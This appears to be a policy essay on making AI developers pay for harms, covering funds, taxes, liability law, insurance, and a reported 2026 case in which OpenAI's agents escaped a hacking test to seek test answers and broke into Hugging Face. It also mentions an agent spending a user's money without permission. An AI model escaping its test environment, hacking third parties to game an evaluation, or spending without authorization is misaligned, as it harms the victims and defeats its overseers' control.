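Compensation funds would not necessarily cover small losses. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. Almost nobody would sue over that amount, and Haykel suggests starting with a pilot fund for unauthorized transactions above a minimum size, which could exclude a purchase that small. Checking thousands of such claims might cost more than paying them. Requiring developers to refund their users automatically would be cheaper, but it would not help people who never used the product.

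### Does a levy still deter?

Suppose a fund pays out $30 million a year and charges three developers by market share. Developer C, which has 20% of the market, could spend $5 million on safeguards that would prevent $10 million of claims. Its levy would fall by only $2 million, so it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguards. If the fund instead charged each developer for the claims traced to it, C would save the full $10 million.

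A market-share levy still deters somewhat, because each extra sale increases a developer's contribution, which raises prices and leads people to use AI a little less. A fixed fee unrelated to sales would not discourage use. But the levy doesn't reward developers for taking precautions, just as taxing the factory in the earlier example on its output instead of its smoke would lead the owner to produce less but not to fit the filter. New Zealand's national accident scheme, which largely replaces lawsuits over personal injuries, has the same weakness. It collects part of its money through a fuel tax, so people who drive more pay more, but careful drivers pay no less than careless ones.

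Membership also has to be compulsory. If a flat-rate fund is voluntary, the safest developers will leave to avoid subsidizing the others, and the levy on those who remain will rise. Haykel warns of this, as do Erdélyi and Erdélyi.

One remedy is to charge each developer according to its risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government insurance scheme that would do this. Estimates from experts, including the developers, would set the fees. Because developers have a reason to understate their own risk, Trout would use a scoring method that rewards honest answers even when nobody can check them. The fees could help pay for safety research. Haykel also points out that fund administrators lack the claims data they need to set contributions, and suggests that the government collect reports of AI incidents.

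Another remedy is for the fund to pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does. The fund would still have to work out who caused each harm, but its staff would be better placed to do this than a single victim, because they would see thousands of claims and might notice that many involved the same model. This approach seems better suited to common harms, and risk-based fees to disasters that have not happened yet.

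A fund could also draw on general taxation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the public would then pay for damage done by private companies while the companies kept the profits. It finds that few scholars favour schemes that the state underwrites entirely, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

### What an AI tax would measure

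A tax requires even less information about individual harms, since nobody has to submit a claim. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes three reasons to tax AI: to correct behaviour by charging for harm, to redistribute money to people harmed by AI, and to pay for the industry's regulators. These aims can conflict. If every company stops the harmful activity to avoid a corrective tax, the tax raises no money for victims or regulators. A tax on profits raises money more reliably but gives companies little reason to change what they do.

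A corrective tax has to fall on the harmful activity or something close to it. Weil pointed out that this is easier for carbon dioxide than for AI. A government can count AI computation or tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), but neither measures danger. At a tax of $1 per million tokens, a criminal who uses 1 million tokens to write scam emails would pay $1, while a bank that uses 10 billion tokens to detect fraud would pay $10,000.

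Each possible tax base also gives companies a different way to avoid the tax. Faivre and Cen explain that a tax on tokens or on access to models would mostly miss training. A tax on purchases of computing power would cover training, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. A tax on data centres' electricity would close that gap, but it would also fall on ordinary web services unless officials could separate AI from everything else running on the same machines. If a government taxed "AI companies" instead, companies might split themselves up or relabel their products.

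A developer might pass the cost of a tax on to its customers, such as a small clinic that uses its model, by raising prices. A corrective tax is partly meant to do this, since higher prices discourage use, but the effect is harder to defend when the aim is to make rich companies share their gains. Companies can also move to avoid a tax. A state that taxes data centres may lose them to its neighbour, and people elsewhere will use the same models at the same risk. Faivre and Cen think taxes on the use of AI are harder to avoid by moving.

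They regard privacy loss and discrimination as poor subjects for taxation, partly because these harms are hard to value. An employer that could pay $100 for every applicant its software rejected because of race might also treat the payments as a business expense. The tax would imply that some discrimination is acceptable if the employer pays for it, whereas the law usually forbids it. Elliott and Esty made a similar objection to charging for pollution that a factory could reasonably stop.

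Emissions trading is another way to set a price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a version for AI computation. In the simplest trading scheme, each company receives allowances for a fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 90%, a company that used 1,000 units would receive 900 allowances and have to save 100 units or buy allowances from a more efficient rival. The proposal aims to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. It would do little about misuse, since a company could meet its cap with an efficient model that was just as useful to hackers.

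Bornstein and Bedi also mention a scheme that would price harm more directly. A developer would pay the government a deposit when releasing a model and get the money back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems. Because the government would already hold the money if something went wrong, the developer could not avoid paying by going bankrupt. However, the developer could lose no more than the deposit, and someone would still have to decide whether its model had caused the problem.

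### Data centres

Governments have made most progress where the harm is easiest to measure. Data centres need so much electricity that power companies must build new lines and plants, and households can end up paying part of the cost. The power company AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

Ohio's regulator responded by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. If a data centre reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40, it pays for 85. Without this rule, the power company might build for 100 megawatts and recover the cost of the unused part from other customers. The rule resembles the original 1972 principle, since the data centre pays for measures taken because of it but not for other damage. It also gives developers a reason not to reserve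 more power than they need.

In 2026 Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. There is little evidence yet of how the Virginia and Ohio measures have affected household bills, and critics argue that Ohio's protection has flaws.

Even a substantial electricity tax would add little to the cost of an ordinary chatbot query. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin for a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. A typical query in 2025 used at most about 0.34 watt-hours, so the tax would be at most about $18 per million queries. Agents that work for hours use much more electricity, but their tax would still depend on how much they used, not on what they did with it. Bornstein and Bedi also object that a flat rate would penalize data centres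 that run on clean power.

### Is job loss an externality?

Frazier would also charge the companies whose use of AI contributes most to unemployment. People disagree about whether this would be a payment for an externality. Suppose a firm replaces a translator who earns $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $30,000. The translator loses $50,000, but the firm or its customers gain $20,000 and the AI company receives the other $30,000. Economists usually do not count such losses as externalities that need correcting, because they pass through market prices and other people gain what the translator loses, whereas nobody gains what neighbours lose when smoke damages their lungs. On this view, a tax high enough to save the translator's job would waste $20,000 a year, and the government should instead pay for retraining or unemployment benefits out of general taxation.

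The same reasoning applies to part of the rise in electricity bills. If data centres bid up the price of power, customers lose what power producers gain. But if households pay for lines that were built for a data centre and never used, the data centre has shifted a real cost onto them. Ohio's rule addresses only the cost of unused lines.

Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but they argue that it can have wider costs. One comes from the tax system. An American employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on top of wages, so a translator with a $50,000 salary costs the firm $53,825. The firm would therefore switch to an AI service costing $52,000, even though the service costs more than the translator's salary. The government would lose the tax and might also have to pay benefits. This is a good reason to tax labour and AI more evenly, though it is hard to define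 the "pay" of an AI system.

Falk and Tsoukalas, whose model Faivre and Cen cite, argue that layoffs also reduce demand. Laid-off workers buy less, and most of the lost sales are at firms other than their former employer. Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers, and the translator cuts spending by $30,000, which costs each firm $3,000 in profit. The translator's employer saves $20,000 on wages, so it is still $17,000 better off, while the other nine firms lose $27,000 between them. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. A Pigouvian tax of $27,000 per replaced worker would charge each firm for the losses it causes the others, and no firm would then replace a worker.

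This argument depends on what happens to the $50,000 that used to go to the translator. If the firm's owners and the AI company spend it, or the translator soon finds another job, total demand won't necessarily fall. A central bank can also cut interest rates to support spending. The case for the tax is much stronger if AI replaces people faster than they can find new work, and if the gains go mainly to people who save them.

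Even then, Frazier's plan would have trouble identifying who caused the job losses. A start-up that uses AI in place of staff might take customers from an older company, which then dismisses 500 people. A charge based on layoffs would fall on the older company, even if it had adopted no AI, and the start-up would pay nothing because it dismissed nobody.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public fund. The tax would not depend on how much harm a company caused, so a careful developer and a reckless one would each hand over half their stock. It would give the public a share of AI's profits, but it would not by itself make developers safer, because it would halve both the owners' gains from a risky release and their losses from a disaster.

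## Who pays after the AI agent break-ins, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI (2026) explained that its staff were testing how well several models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off, and that the models got out of the test environment to look for the test answers. This is close to an ideal case for making a developer pay for harm, because the victim is known and the developer admits its models were responsible. Even so, OpenAI has apparently not compensated Hugging Face.

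### What happened in July

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. They could tell that the intruder was an AI agent, but not which model it used.

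On 21 July, OpenAI said that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A week later it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the activity. But *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

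There had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it saw models escaping in late May and let the test continue, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

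Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. Instead, he asked it to publish complete records of what the agents did and to give $100 million worth of computing power to people building cyber defences (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). The computing power would go towards preventing future attacks, not compensating Hugging Face for its own losses. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). It has apparently announced no payment since, though it did help with the investigation and give Hugging Face access to a programme that offers its models to cyber defenders.

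On 29 September, a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California for "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident, and it wants an injunction against further unauthorized access. Its main claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not let private parties collect damages, so winning would change OpenAI's conduct without compensating anyone for the break-in.

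The group also alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion knowingly or through "willful blindness". This may be hard to prove if the staff learned about the intrusion days later, although the warnings in May help the group's case. A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, but a claimant must still prove the rest of the case. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

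California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That claim, if true, is a stronger reason to sue the other labs too than to excuse OpenAI.

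### Is advanced AI ultrahazardous?

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, thinks courts already have a suitable rule in strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, another name for the abnormally dangerous ones Weil had in mind. He argues that advanced AI belongs among them because models are getting better at hacking computer systems and nobody can make their safeguards perfect. Strict liability would also save juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. A company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it might each have to pay the full loss.

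Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. Hugging Face's losses were stolen data and an expensive clean-up. Courts might extend the rule, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, or state legislatures could do so.

The July break-ins are also a weaker example of the need for strict liability than Porcaro suggests. Strict liability matters most when harm occurs despite reasonable care, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and continued the test after seeing models escape. A court might well find that negligent. Hugging Face could have more trouble with the type of loss than with proving fault, because American negligence law often denies compensation for financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage.

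### The ARCH Act

A state could settle some of these questions by passing the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, the model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach that total. The bill puts the 10^26 figure in square brackets, so each state can choose its own.

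A harm is catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something similarly vital to the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over 12 months, so the Act can cover harm spread across many victims. If a model's failures caused $50,000 of property damage to each of 25,000 businesses in a year, the total would be $1.25 billion and the Act would apply. With 19,000 businesses, the total would be $950 million and none of them could claim under the Act. The bill does not make clear whether stolen money or lost data counts as property damage.

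Every frontier developer that contributed to the model is jointly and severally liable, and a developer that pays the victims can recover from the others in proportion to each one's contribution to the harm. A start-up that cheaply removed the model's safeguards would not be a frontier developer, so it would owe nothing under the Act, though victims could still sue it for negligence. The Act also exempts companies that deploy or resell a model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users.

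Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, are liable for catastrophes that occur within five years of release, including those caused by modified copies. The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable, a condition the Act does not impose on other developers. The Act therefore seems to treat open release slightly more leniently, even though open release is harder to reverse.

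The Act would void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one for liability under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers now use contracts to pass their liability to smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the models. Read literally, the ban would also cover liability insurance, since an insurer agrees to indemnify the developer. The drafters presumably did not intend this, but a state that wanted developers to be insured would need to add an exception. The Act does not require any insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

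The Act would not have helped Hugging Face, because the July break-ins caused no known deaths or injuries, no reported disruption of critical infrastructure, and nothing close to $1 billion in property damage. The Act does cover internal tests, since liability doesn't depend on a model's release, and a developer could not argue in its defence that the agents acted unexpectedly. But it imposes no liability for near misses like these, for which Weil wanted punitive damages.

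### Washington's change of direction

Politicians in Washington responded to the break-ins with several proposals to make developers pay. In late September, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

In October the Trump administration backed liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October Trump's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not specify the penalty for refusing. Legal experts doubted that existing law was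 strong enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security said it was unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for harm their models contribute to, or whether users share the responsibility.

A House Democrat has since drafted legislation that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks.

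Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, took a different approach in its own draft bill. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. The provisions Ghaffary describes are meant to prevent harm and don't specify who pays if it occurs.

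By November the administration was more worried about companies keeping incidents secret. At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, called this a turnaround from October. Agencies can withhold their own penalties but can't waive claims by victims or states, and California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

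### Paying for harm and admitting to it

The officials had identified a real conflict. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI said so, and no one could have sued OpenAI without that information. There may be many similar cases. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible incidents of problematic behaviour by AI agents, and often only the developer's records will show what happened.

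Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage to a company that cannot identify the agent's developer. If the developer admits responsibility, it pays $10 million. If it stays silent and there is a 20% chance that someone traces the agent to it, it expects to pay $2 million. The amount a developer can expect to save by staying silent grows as courts more reliably make identified developers pay.

Easing regulatory penalties does not solve this on its own. If an agency would also have fined the developer $5 million, waiving the fine for companies that report would cut the cost of admitting responsibility from $15 million to $10 million. Staying silent would have an expected cost of $3 million (20% of $15 million), so the developer would still prefer to hide the incident. If the law also waived the victim's claim, the developer would report, but the victim would bear the loss and the developer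 would have less reason to prevent the next incident.

Keeping the victim's claim and punishing concealment heavily would be better. In this example, a penalty of more than $40 million for hiding an incident would make reporting it cheaper, since 20% of $50 million is $10 million. The task force's October warning suggested this approach but specified no penalty. American aviation offers a precedent for a more limited amnesty. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the scheme does not excuse accidents or crimes, or stop injured people from suing.

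### Europe's new product rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. If a company had breached a duty of care, courts could have presumed in some cases that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

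The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, remains in force. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not negligent, but only if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Strict liability under the ARCH Act does not require a defect.

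Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work, but not for purely financial losses.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breached a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes a defect. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. In many countries, it can also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.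 This defence could matter for AI because researchers still struggle to predict how models will behave.

| Harm | ARCH Act | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's clean-up costs | Not covered, because the harm is too small | Not covered, because only individuals can claim |
| A faulty medical AI system injures one patient | Not covered, because the harm is too small | Covered |
| A faulty AI agent deletes a family's files | Not covered, because the harm is too small | Covered |
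| A criminal uses a model to steal someone's savings | Not covered, because the harm is too small | Not covered, because the loss is purely financial |
| A frontier model helps hackers do $2 billion of damage to factories | Covered | Not covered, because the property is used only for business |

A second problem for Hugging Face in Europe would be that one of the models involved was an internal prototype. OpenAI never put it on the market, so it would probably not count as a product under the directive. Constantin notes that the EU's AI rules may not cover it either.

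The break-ins have revived calls in the European Parliament for an AI liability law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members who have pointed to gaps in the law (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). He says they are concerned that the public and European businesses are not fully protected when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough. But the Act mainly lets regulators investigate and fine companies, and a fine does not compensate a business that an agent has hacked.

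### Insurers withdraw

Even a good liability law works only if developers can pay, and insurers are becoming less willing to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The *Financial Times* had reported in late 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. It also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage needed to trigger the ARCH Act.

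Insurers are especially afraid of many customers suffering losses at the same time. An insurer might have 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. But if the customers all use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that it fails for all of them at once, the insurer usually pays nothing and occasionally owes $10 billion. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive a bad year.

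In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policy measures to strengthen the insurance market, arguing that insurance can speed up the adoption of AI. Businesses may hesitate to use a technology if they can't insure against its mistakes.

Frontier developers could instead insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund safety research. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, they consider lawsuits slow and likely to end in settlements, and they would rather have experts investigate what went wrong.

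A mutual would let careful developers inspect the rivals whose mistakes they might have to pay for. If OpenAI had belonged to one, the other members would have had a financial reason to ask about the escapes in May. Members might also share incident reports with the mutual more readily than with the public. But a handful of developers cannot spread risk widely, and they might agree on lax standards that suit them all. They would also have little reason to join unless the law exposed them to large claims or made membership compulsory.

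Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the industry. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer might sell $500 million of three-year bonds and put the proceeds in a trust. Investors would receive interest on the money plus, say, $25 million a year from the developer. If an AI catastrophe occurred within three years, the trust would pay the victims and the investors would lose their money. Otherwise the investors would get it back. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt. The developer's annual payment would also provide a public estimate of the risk, because investors would demand more from a developer they considered reckless.

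The main difficulty is deciding when the bonds should pay out. Some hurricane bonds use measurements such as wind speed or air pressure, which investors can check within days. No comparable measurement exists for AI. If the bonds paid out only when a particular developer's model had caused the damage, victims might have to wait years for investigators to establish that. A bond that paid out after any sufficiently large cyberattack would pay much sooner, but the developer would be paying for attacks that did not involve its models, and better safeguards would do less to reduce its costs.
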